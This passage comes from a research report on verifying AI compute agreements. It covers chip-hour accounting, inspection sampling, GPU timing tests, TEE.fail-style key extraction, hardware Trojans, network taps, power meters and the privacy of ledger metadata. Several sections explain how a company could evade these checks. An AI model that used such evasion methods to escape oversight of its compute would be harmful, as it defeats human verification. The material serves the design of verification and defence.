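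No single assumption about utilisation suits every job, because it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training programs often repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, which keeps the chip busy without adding to the useful work. Training speed can also vary with the time of day, as it did by 1 to 2 per cent when Meta trained its Llama 3 models. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable for each kind of job in practice, and helping honest companies to reach it. Between rival states, that help would amount to a transfer of technology, though the recipient could pay for it.

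If trusted software on the chip recorded when each job started and finished, the government would depend less on these estimates. But the software would need a reliable clock. If it measured time by counting the chip's clock cycles and the company ran the chip 10 per cent too fast, the certificates would record 27 days of work as 30, leaving about 6.5 million chip-hours free. The government could check the chip's clock using a nonce it sends at the start of each job and a ledger timestamp at the end.

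#### Idle chips and false alarms

An honest company will have unexplained hours too, because chips wait for work, break down, or stand idle while a job restarts after a crash. Suppose the share of hours that honest companies leave unexplained each month is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the government investigates anything above 5 per cent, an honest company will trigger an investigation about once in 44 months. With 50 such companies, the government would have roughly one false alarm a month. Raising the limit to 6 per cent would reduce this to one every 15 months, but would let companies hide more work.

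The company could shrink the unexplained share by having its chips sign certificates for idle time. The government would have to check these too, since a cheating company would report its secret jobs as idle time. An inspector could examine a chip reported as broken and seal it until it was repaired. A power meter could show whether a chip reported as having no job to run was drawing more current than an idle chip should.

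When the figures remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend escalating gradually. The government could ask for an explanation, then concentrate its inspections on the halls with the most missing hours, then demand more detail about the jobs there. In an extreme case, it could ask the company to switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. A partial penalty could deter a company from building up a large violation out of small gaps, each too unclear to punish fully. The International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to an unclear result by rechecking a nuclear facility's entire stock. This is slow and costly, which gives the owner a reason to keep good records.

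The government can also ask the company's staff. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and some of them would know about an unrecorded job. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant employees to a building that the government controls, where they could compare the declarations with what they know. All visits would last equally long, so the company could not identify an informant by how long they talked. These interviews may still fail if only a few loyal employees know about the secret work.

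#### Making leftover hours less useful

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips so that unexplained hours are harder to combine into one training run. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside that would carry text but not the updates that training requires.

Suppose a group of chips has an outside link that carries 10 megabits a second. If the group writes 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the text uses about a third of the link's capacity. Sending one update for a model with 100 billion parameters, which is 200 gigabytes, would take 44 hours. Working alone at 40 per cent utilisation, the group could perform only about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. With these limits, the government could tolerate unexplained hours in many such groups.

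Scher and Thiergart think this would need physical access to the chips and only minor changes to existing technology. It would not stop the company from using the groups to generate text for reinforcement learning, since text fits through the slow link. They also warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large run together. A government that exempted small data centres from accounting would therefore leave a gap.

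### How many chips to inspect

Accounting can show that hours are missing from the records, but not what the chips did during those hours. An inspection might reveal this if the chips take the random snapshots Shavit proposes. An inspector can still find the hashes of those snapshots on the chips even if the company withholds the records of a run.

The inspector confirms that the chip has the serial number the government asked for, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. If a hash has no matching training record, the company has left a record out. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its data center could remove sensitive parts, such as storage drives, and send the servers to a neutral site.

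Rearranging the earlier formula for the chance of catching a run gives the number of inspections, s, that the government needs to catch it with probability p:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−fT)))

As before, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, T is the length of the run in days, and u is the share of the company's chips that took part. The size of the run sets a minimum for that share. If the run takes H operations, one chip can perform a operations in a day, and the company has C chips, then

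u ≥ H/(aTC)

A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations is just under the EU's threshold. Each of the company's 100,000 H100s performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so finishing the run in 30 days takes about 3,820 of them. With 0.1 snapshots a day, a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run again requires about 62 inspections a month.

The calculation assumes the company uses its chips at their full rated speed, which is the hardest case for the inspectors. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and about 24 inspections would be enough.

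#### Longer runs, wider runs and partners

Sixty-two inspections a month add up to about 758 a year, whereas Shavit's table gives 771 for the same run, on the assumption that the company spreads it over a whole year using only 314 chips. Each inspection is then much less likely to find a participating chip, but the inspectors make 12 times as many inspections before the run ends. If they kept to 62 a month, their overall chance of catching the run would fall only from 90 to 89.6 per cent. Shavit tried many combinations of run size and length, and found that stretching a run never reduced the chance of detection by more than 5 per cent. Stretching a run also delays detection, which matters if the government wants to stop the run before it finishes.

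Using more chips for a shorter time is worse for the company. If it finished the run in three days on 38,200 chips, only 26 per cent of them would hold a snapshot, but that would still be so many chips that 62 inspections would almost certainly find a snapshot.

Sharing the run with other companies hides it better if the government checks only one of them. Suppose 20 companies, each with 100,000 H100s, contribute 191 chips apiece. Inspecting 62 chips at one company would have only about a one in nine chance of exposing the run. Inspecting 62 at each of the 20 would restore the chance to 90 per cent. An international verifier therefore has to treat the world's chips as one pool, in case a state makes its companies share a run.

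#### Faster chips and a larger stock

Shavit made these calculations in 2023, and chips have since become faster and more numerous. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The table assumes a world stock of 20 million chips in 2026, all as fast as a B200. The true stock is uncertain. It includes many slower chips, which would make a run easier to find.

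| Chips in the pool | Size of the run | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,820 | 62 |
| 100,000 B200s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 142 |
| 20 million B200s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 28,500 |
| 20 million B200s | 10²⁷ | 171,000 | 280 |

Replacing H100s with B200s more than doubles the number of inspections needed, because the company can hide the same run on fewer chips. Checking the whole world for such a run would take about 340,000 inspections a year, or some 340 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed. He projected a need for 232 inspectors for ten million chips somewhat faster than the B200. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so either number seems manageable for a similar organisation.

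A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be far easier to enforce. Shavit expects inspections to remain practical for runs near the frontier, even as a fixed limit becomes harder to enforce. All of this depends on snapshot firmware that nobody has yet built, and on inspectors being able to recognise a chip whose firmware the owner has bypassed.

### Tests that do not rely on the chip's logs

A government could also test directly whether a supposedly idle chip is busy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) gave GPUs puzzles and timed their answers. A GPU already running a language model has less capacity to spare, so it should answer more slowly. The method doesn't require the government to trust the GPU's firmware, its activity counters or the computer that controls it.

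They tried four tests, two on NVIDIA's T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU, and two on the H100.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a set value | T4 | Answers took longer beside a language model, and longer still beside a larger one |
| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step depending on the last | T4 | Times were much more predictable than for proof-of-work, and language models lengthened them |
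| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, using the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 | Larger language models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Hash random data that should be in the GPU's own fast memory | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory |

Proof-of-work times depend heavily on luck: they follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. The average of 100 times is therefore uncertain by about 10 per cent, and the government would need at least 100 to distinguish a 20 per cent slowdown from chance. The delay function gives a clearer result from fewer attempts, but it mainly tests the GPU's general-purpose circuits, while matrix multiplication tests the circuits that matter most for AI.

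In the memory test, Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data, then asked for a hash of it at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. When they also loaded a language model with 72 billion parameters, there wasn't enough room for both, and part of the random data spilled into the server's slower memory. The hash then took longer to return, which revealed the spill. An owner could pass the test by keeping the random data in place, but the model would then run much more slowly.

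The three puzzle tests ran continuously, so they used extra power and slowed down legitimate work. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or legitimate work, because the GPU was free between challenges, but the test took up most of the memory.

These results show that the tests respond to other work on the same GPU, but they don't yet show how well the tests would catch cheating. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for particular GPUs or measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss violations. They describe the tests as statistical signals, not proof. The competing programs in their timing experiments were language models answering requests, so the experiments did not test the effect of a large training run across many GPUs.

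A company could also cheat by having a different GPU answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU, but this cannot distinguish one H100 from another. They consider that acceptable for their purposes, but it is a serious weakness for a government checking that chips are idle, because a company could keep a few spare H100s to answer challenges meant for thousands of busy ones. Challenging all the supposedly idle chips at once would help, since the company would then need a spare for each busy chip.

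The memory test seems best suited to chips that the company has declared idle. An honest company loses little by filling these chips' memory with random data, but a dishonest one would have only about 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes left for a secret job.

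## Tampering by the chip's owner or maker, and monitors outside the chip

The counters, snapshots and certificates that would show what a chip has done depend on hardware in the company's buildings. The company can open a server, attach instruments to it, and replace it if the attempt destroys it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a web page about an attack of the same name, explains that attestation is meant to protect tenants of rented servers. Chipmakers did not design it to withstand an owner who can do these things.

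A company under inspection gains directly from breaking the protection, and its government may help. Baker and colleagues consider cases where the chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user all work together against the verifier. Many of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an owner can cheaply break the CPU's part of the protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to a server and targets the data passing between the CPU and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), it extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. CyberInsider put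 the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000. TEE.fail was the first such attack on servers with DDR5 memory. Two attacks from a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with the older DDR4.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, as SecurityWeek reported, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix.

The attack affects GPUs indirectly, because the researchers could use stolen CPU keys to pass attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running AI work outside any protected area. The published accounts don't describe the theft of a GPU device key, so a GPU's signature is still good evidence that the GPU is genuine. The attack weakens workload certificates more, because they also depend on software that runs on the CPU. A company with the CPU's attestation key could sign a report naming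 the approved software while running something else.

Ansari argues that laboratory attacks on individual chips do not scale, because even a state could not afford to open and edit thousands of them. An attack with $1,000 of equipment weakens that argument. To hide the work of 5,000 GPUs, a company would need keys from 625 servers with eight GPUs each. If each server took one technician a day, ten technicians would finish in about three months. The company might worry more that one of them would reveal the work than about the cost.

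TEE.fail follows many earlier failures. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected environments each year from 2023 to 2025. One of them, CacheWarp, was the first to break the integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines using only software. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that let an attacker load malicious low-level code into AMD processors. Baker and colleagues write that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

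A high count of reported flaws partly reflects how hard people have looked for them. When Baker and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme that paid outsiders to report flaws, so the lack of a published theft of a GPU's device key is only weak evidence that the key is safe.

Security can improve with sustained effort. In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners often bypassed secure boot, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. AI chips are harder to secure, because extra security can slow the chip and delay its release, and nobody can patch a flaw in a finished circuit. In 2026, AI systems that find software flaws add to the risk. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that hostile states have AI help with their attacks, though Baker and colleagues expect similar tools to help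 defenders find flaws.

### Hidden circuits and colluding makers

A state could also have its chipmakers build a weakness into the chips before anyone buys them. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips, because one design change affects every chip in a production run. A hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, might leak the device key or stop a counter when it receives a particular signal. A colluding maker could also understate the chips' speed. If the chips ran 20 per cent faster than their published rating, a company with 100,000 of them would have unrecorded capacity equal to 20,000 extra chips.

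Scanning a sample of chips can expose some of these tricks. It would work roughly as follows.

1. An inspector picks chips at random from those already in use, so the maker can't prepare clean ones.
2. A laboratory strips each chip layer by layer and photographs every layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software reconstructs the circuit from the images and compares it with the design that the maker has disclosed.
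4. Specialists search the disclosed design itself for back doors, since the factory may have faithfully built a bad design.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, the laboratory can dig down to a different layer in each of several copies of the chip, or examine only the security processor. The laboratory also needs to read the chip's permanent startup code, because malicious startup code could report a false hash of itself.

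Scanning destroys the chip, so checking a large sample is expensive. Scanning one chip would be enough if the maker had altered every chip. If it had altered one in 100, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million.

These odds assume that the alteration is visible under a microscope. Cankaya cites research on a Trojan that added no components and left the layout unchanged. It altered only the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Examining more chips would not help if the microscope cannot detect the change. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and cite work suggesting that laboratories could find Trojans made from analogue components, but those Trojans add something to the chip.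 A clean scan is therefore much stronger evidence against added circuits than against sabotage in general.

A cheat would also have to keep the tampering secret inside the factory. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state could limit how many people know by using a small, vetted team, but someone else might notice the missing approvals.

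Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. He recommends that researchers give much lower priority to designing AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks might become secure enough over a longer period, and note that nothing else gives such a detailed view of a chip's work. For an agreement that has to start with chips already in use, Cankaya's advice seems safer.

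### Guards, seals and random inspection

A verifier may not need unbreakable hardware if the company is a covert adversary, since such a company has to avoid detection every time. Suppose each server it tampered with had a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. If the company tampered with 625 servers and the risks were independent, its chance of escaping would be

0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent

One failed attempt is enough to expose a covert adversary, whereas an attacker that doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying. Cankaya uses this difference to justify several imperfect layers of defence instead of a single perfect layer.

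He also raises the best objection to the calculation. The company can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, then use only methods that have worked reliably. The risks are then not independent, because a method that leaves no trace on one server will probably leave none on the other 624. The government therefore needs a chance of catching the people who open the servers, as well as of finding marks on the hardware.

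For this reason, Cankaya makes physical security a condition of his design. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the monitoring equipment, and everyone who enters the building or touches a device. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts at random. Each team would include people from different backgrounds who could watch one another, to make it harder for either side to recruit the whole team.

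Much of this has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that show signs of tampering, and data centres already have security cameras. The agency also checks buildings against their plans during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same to find hidden rooms. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors to protect its secrets.

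Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, but it takes a lot of labour. He cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding form of auditing not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. That form would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

An inspection may also produce a result that nobody can explain. A hash might fail to match because the company cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because of an error in the checking software. If the government dismisses such mismatches, the company can pass off cheating as equipment failure. If it treats each one as a violation, the agreement won't last long. Cankaya wants both sides to measure how often equipment fails without any cheating before the agreement begins, and to agree on a series of investigations that ends in a finding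 of error or malice. He has not designed that procedure and asks readers for ideas.

### Hashing traffic outside the chip

Cankaya wrote his working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. His system doesn't depend on the AI chips' own reports being accurate. It divides a data centre into pods of perhaps a few hundred chips and monitors the data entering and leaving each pod. The monitor is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timed records of their traffic, and telecoms companies use them for lawful interception.

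When a customer sends a question to a language model running in one of the company's pods, the system records the exchange in five steps.

1. The question enters the pod over an optical fibre, and the answer leaves over the same link. File transfers and other customers' requests share the link, and the tap receives a copy of everything.
2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group. It does this with a simple fixed circuit that runs no software and does not interpret the contents.
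3. The tap sends out the hashes. The company and the government receive identical copies and each note the time of arrival.
4. The company computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. Any difference would show that the tap had sent something else.
5. The company stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each series of hashes covers, such as an answer or a downloaded file.

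The government now holds only hashes. Months later, it can challenge some of them.

1. The government chooses hashes at random and sends the list into a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre. The link carries data in one direction only.
2. The company loads the matching traffic into the room's computers, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. The computers hash the traffic and compare the results with the government's hashes. If any traffic is missing or altered, the company has failed the challenge.
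4. The computers run the model on the question again and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Screening software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether this use of it was allowed.
6. If the computers all reach the same result, it leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy.

The company cannot rewrite the answer between the two stages, because the government has held its hash since the day the model produced it. The government can also rescreen old traffic with better software, so a company that wants to hide something has to guess what future tests will look for.

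Storing the traffic at the edge of a pod looks manageable. If a pod writes 100,000 tokens a second, like the group of 128 chips described earlier, its answers take up about 35 gigabytes a day. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the size of the requests and answers alone, or roughly 3.5 terabytes a day for this pod. The company can store less if it can reproduce the traffic exactly on demand.

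### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The evaluation room would contain at least three small computer clusters. The company trusts one, the government trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. They come from separate suppliers and run different software, but all receive the same inputs. Nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. Each side therefore has to rely only on the cluster it trusts, as the table shows.

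| Dishonest device | What its maker might attempt | Why the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The company's cluster | Pass a forbidden job as permitted | The government's cluster gives a different result, which blocks the release and starts an investigation |
| The government's cluster | Hide some of the model's weights in the result | The company's cluster gives a different result, so nothing leaves the room |
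| The government's tap | Send out customers' data in place of hashes | The company recomputes the hashes and finds the difference |
| The company's forwarding equipment | Change or drop hashes on their way to the government | The tap receives a copy of what the equipment forwarded and compares it with the original |
| A GPU that repeats the job | Return the company's claimed answer without running the model | The computer controlling the GPU withholds the claimed answer, so the GPU has nothing to copy |

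The government's tap could hide data in the timing of its signals or in small variations of the light. To guard against this, the company's forwarding equipment converts each signal to electricity and sends it out again as new light, at slightly altered times.

Repeating a model's work requires a fast chip, and fast chips are too complicated to trust. Cankaya therefore pairs each one with a small, simple computer that its owner trusts. The small computer gives the fast chip the question and the model, receives an answer, and itself compares that answer with the original. A compromised chip could still cause a false alarm by returning a wrong answer, but it could help the company pass the check only by doing the computation correctly.

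The two sides have to share some parts, mainly fibre splitters, one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. These contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If a closer examination would destroy a part, the inspector can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

This arrangement fails if one flaw affects every cluster, so the clusters' hardware and software should differ as much as possible. However, the clusters must produce identical results, which is harder on different machines. Cankaya's earlier work on reproducing a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU would help, but he has demonstrated it only on a small model.

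### What the design still assumes

The taps are useful only in data centres that the government knows about, so the design still needs a chip registry or some other way to find hidden sites. It also needs guards for as long as the equipment is in use, since a company that could replace a tap unobserved could send the government false hashes. Cankaya has not worked out how to install the taps securely or how to power them.

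The company must also have no other way to move data in or out of a pod. The fastest routes that need to be blocked are radio signals and power cables. Cankaya does not aim to eliminate every leak, and thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a 200-gigabyte model would take about 51 years. The same channel could still carry about 31 tokens of text a second, which is only 0.03 per cent of the pod's output in the earlier example but would be enough for a short answer to an important question.

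Much of the traffic has nothing to do with customers' questions. Engineers log in to repair machines, and servers exchange routine messages. Cankaya wants the evaluation room to be able to recompute almost all outgoing traffic, because unexplained traffic could hide data. He asks readers how practical this would be, so it is best regarded as an open engineering problem.

Training is also difficult to monitor, because the tap at the edge of a pod does not record what the chips inside send one another. The company could load data once, train without further traffic in or out, and keep the weights in the pod. But at the speed assumed earlier, a single pod of 256 H100s would need just over three years to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Larger training runs join many pods together, so the government would have to draw the perimeter around the whole cluster or tap the much busier links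 inside it.

No one has built the complete system. Researchers have largely solved the problem of hashing traffic fast enough, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it. He also wants a fixed-circuit device that removes hidden signals from packet headers, but no such device exists yet. He calls the paper a working draft and invites corrections. He aims to install the equipment within weeks or months and keep its cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's price, ideally below 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, these limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

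### Taps, FlexHEG devices and power sensors

Other monitors would sit closer to the chip or measure it from a greater distance. The table compares the main options.

| Monitor | What it records | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap at the edge of a pod | Requests, answers and files that enter or leave | Goal of 1 to 10 per cent of the hardware's price | Most parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system |
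| Tap between servers | Data that servers exchange, including updates during training | Higher, because each link carries around 100 gigabytes a second | Researchers are still studying how to tap such fast links |
| FlexHEG device | All instructions and data going to and from an AI chip | Unknown, with an unmeasured effect on the chip's speed | No working prototype |
| Power sensor | Electricity use over time | Low, since ordinary meters can do it | Ready for rough estimates, but not for identifying particular jobs |

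Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") design encloses a guarantee processor with each AI chip. According to Ansari, the processor could count operations, hash training data and sign records. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself by blowing fuses.

This would give a verifier a much more complete record than a tap at the edge of a pod, but it would leave a complex, security-critical processor in the owner's possession for years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for research on FlexHEG devices in 2024, less than the price of 140 H100s.

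Taps between servers would capture more of a training run than taps at the edge of a pod, but storing everything is impractical. At 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues would instead record random samples, including the small programs that the GPUs run. The government would rerun some of these programs, then work out whether the samples fit the job the company declared, though no one has solved that second step. Tapping the links between individual chips would be harder still, because they carry terabytes a second and are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip.

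Encryption also makes monitoring from outside the chip harder. A tap can hash encrypted data, but the evaluation room needs the keys to read it. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys only to chips that the company oversees, or switching off confidential computing during normal operation. Switching it off would remove some of the protection that attestation is supposed to prove, so a government would have to decide whether it trusts attestation or the outside monitors more.

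#### Estimating work from electricity

Power sensors avoid the encryption problem because they don't read any data. A meter on each server would mean 12,500 meters for the company's 100,000 chips, and one per rack would need fewer but give less precise results. The government could estimate the work done from

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The energy is easy to measure, but the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A 10 per cent error in the estimated efficiency could therefore hide a run of 10²⁵ operations every month.

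The government could also compare the rise and fall of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might find a way to do the job with fewer chips while producing the same pattern. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. Meters are therefore better for detecting activity in a supposedly idle hall than for identifying the kind of work being done.

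#### Re-running jobs on a trusted cluster

Power readings cannot show whether a declared job is genuine, so the government would also need to rerun parts of it. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The government supplies, guards and operates the computers. The company controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and cables, and checks that nobody carries data out. In this arrangement the government's computers run the whole test, whereas Cankaya's evaluation room compares results from several parties' computers before releasing anything.

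A government may want the cluster to use the same type of chip as the company, but a colluding maker could have built a back door into that type. To avoid this, the government could ask the company to convert its program for another supplier's chip, or it could imitate the company's chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using a real one. That is too expensive for repeating whole jobs, but repeating one request in a million would add only about 1 per cent to the original cost.

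For chips already in use, the most practical combination is probably a tap at the edge of each pod, a power meter on each server and an evaluation room on the site. The taps can't record what happens inside a pod, but the meters would partly make up for that. If a pod drew full power for 30 days while its tap recorded only enough questions and answers for three days of work, the company would have to explain what the pod did on the other 27 days.

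## What the records reveal, and how to limit it

Signed reports, taps and meters give a government evidence about the company's work, and the same evidence could interest competitors, foreign spies and the police. Cryptography can hide a record's contents but does much less to hide its metadata, such as when the record appeared, how large it is and which key signed it.

### What hashed records still show

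Suppose each of the company's 100,000 chips posts an entry to a public blockchain every hour, and again whenever a job starts or ends. Each entry contains only a hash, the chip's public key and a signature. Nobody can read the underlying report, but a competitor can still learn a lot from the entries.

A competitor can count the different keys to learn the size of the fleet, and new keys show when the company switches on newly delivered chips. The records can also reveal locations when changes in them coincide with local events. If 8,000 chips disappear from the records for 40 minutes on the evening of a power cut in one town, the competitor probably knows where those chips are.

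Training schedules are just as visible. If 5,000 chips start a job in the same minute and finish together 58 days later, the competitor can estimate that the company has trained a model with about 10²⁵ operations, perhaps months before its release. A three-day gap in the middle suggests something went wrong. The records also expose the company's customers. If 400 chips serve a defence ministry and sign far more inference certificates than usual at three in the morning, the increase could alert a foreign intelligence service to unusual activity at the ministry.

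Repeated keys make this worse, because anyone who links one record to a chip can link all of that chip's other records to it. Someone with a photograph of a server and its serial number, and a leaked registry that matches the serial number to a key, would be able to see years of the chip's activity, including work for a previous owner. New firmware gives the chip a new attestation key, but the certificate for that key leads back to the same device key.

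### Guessable records and salts

As the example of the hall number showed, a plain hash protects only data that nobody can guess. Real records are longer, but not by enough. Take a line from the job log that names one of a million possible customers, one of 20 models, one of 50 halls and the hour of the year when the job began. The number of possible lines is

10⁶ × 20 × 50 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹²

A competitor with one fast gaming card, which computes roughly 20 billion hashes a second, could hash every candidate in about seven minutes and see which one matches.

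A commitment prevents this guessing with its random number r, known as a salt. A 256-bit salt multiplies the number of candidates by 2²⁵⁶. Each record needs its own salt, because if the company used one salt for a whole day, opening a single record would reveal it and the competitor could guess the others as before. Separate salts for 2.4 million records take up only 77 megabytes a day.

The salt has to protect everything the company publishes about a record. If a chip signs the readable text and the company publishes the signature, a competitor can test guesses against the signature instead of the hash. The chip should therefore sign the commitment. Merkle proofs can also leak information. In the four-report tree described earlier, the proof for report C includes the hash of report D, so whoever receives the proof can test guesses about D. Attestation reports are less exposed, because each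 contains a nonce and a signature that outsiders can't predict.

An unsalted hash of a model's weights would reveal that a bank was using a particular open model, because anyone can download the model, hash it and compare the results. Private models don't carry this risk, since outsiders can't guess their weights.

### Records that outlast their protection

A company can't remove an entry from a public blockchain, even if it published the entry by accident, because thousands of strangers have copies. Whatever protects the entry must therefore last as long as the information is sensitive, which could be two years for a training schedule and twenty for the location of a military data centre.

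Encrypted records are the riskiest to publish. If the key leaks in 2035, or a quantum computer breaks the method used to exchange it, anyone who kept copies can read the records back to 2026. A salted commitment is safer because it contains no message to decrypt. With a 512-bit salt, each possible record would produce the published hash with about 2²⁵⁶ different salts. Once the company has destroyed the real salt, nobody could identify the true record from the hash, even with unlimited computing power.

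Destroying salts also destroys evidence, because the company can no longer open those records when challenged. An agreement would have to require the company to keep each salt for a set period, say five years, and treat a salt that goes missing sooner as a failed check. Otherwise a covert adversary would discard the salts for records that could expose it.

Salting doesn't hide the dates and keys on the entries, which can reveal more over time. For example, if the company goes bankrupt in 2030 and a court publishes its chip list, readers could match names to entries from 2026.

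### Who sees what

Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains do not keep data confidential unless their designers add that feature, and regard the conflict between transparency and privacy as unsolved. The choice of ledger determines who gets the metadata. The table assumes that the company salts every record and gives the government any salts it needs.

| Arrangement | Competitors and the public | Record-keepers | The government checking the company |
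|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain, one entry per report | Number, timing and signing keys of all entries | The same as the public | The same, plus the contents of records the company opens |
| Permissioned blockchain, one entry per report | Nothing, unless a member leaks it | Every member sees the number, timing and keys | The members' view if it is a member, plus opened records |
| Private log with published roots | One root at fixed intervals | The log's operator sees every entry, while witnesses see only roots and proofs | Roots, proofs and opened records |

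A permissioned blockchain keeps the company's records from the public but not from the members, which in a treaty could include the states the company most wants to keep out. The private log leaks least, especially if the company runs it, but its entry count can still reveal the size of the fleet. Transparency logs normally publish that count along with the root, and dividing 2.4 million entries a day by 24 hourly reports would again give 100,000 chips. The company could hide the number by adding dummy entries until every day's tree had 4,194,304, enough for a fleet of up to about 174,000 chips reporting hourly. The government would then need a way to tell the dummies from real reports.

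A company can reveal less by publishing roots less often, but its records are then weaker evidence. With one root a day, nobody outside can see what hour a job began, and the company has up to a day to invent a record before the root fixes it.

### Counting chips without identifying them

Another approach is to hide which chip signed. In a group signature scheme, each chip has its own private key, but everyone checks the signatures with one public key for the whole group. A valid signature shows that some certified chip produced it. Intel used such a scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, to attest some of its earlier CPUs. Most group signature schemes also give a manager a key that can identify the signer, so either someone has to be trusted with that key or several parties have to share it.

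Full anonymity makes counting impossible. If the government receives 100,000 anonymous signatures, they might come from 95,000 chips, 5,000 of which signed twice. Rotating pseudonyms are a compromise. Each chip adds to its signature a tag

t = F(k, month)

where k is the chip's private key and F is a one-way function, and it proves that it computed the tag correctly. Two reports from one chip in October carry the same tag, so the government counts the chip once. Its November tag looks unrelated. The tag must depend on nothing except the key and the month. If it also depended on the owner's name, a chip that two companies lent each other would count as two.

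Monthly tags are enough for totals such as the number of chips and the hours they worked, but they prevent other checks described earlier. The government could no longer follow a chip through the registry, compare its job counter between months, or pick a chip from last spring's records and inspect it. Revocation is also a problem, because anyone who obtains a leaked k can compute all of that chip's past tags and link its history. NVIDIA's current reports include each GPU's unique number, so the scheme would also need new firmware.

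For a government that has to trace individual chips, a simpler division of access seems better. A small inspection office would see the real identities in a private log, and everyone else would see only roots and totals.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The methods described so far hide records until somebody opens them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about a record without opening it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for such a proof: an honest prover can always produce one, a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

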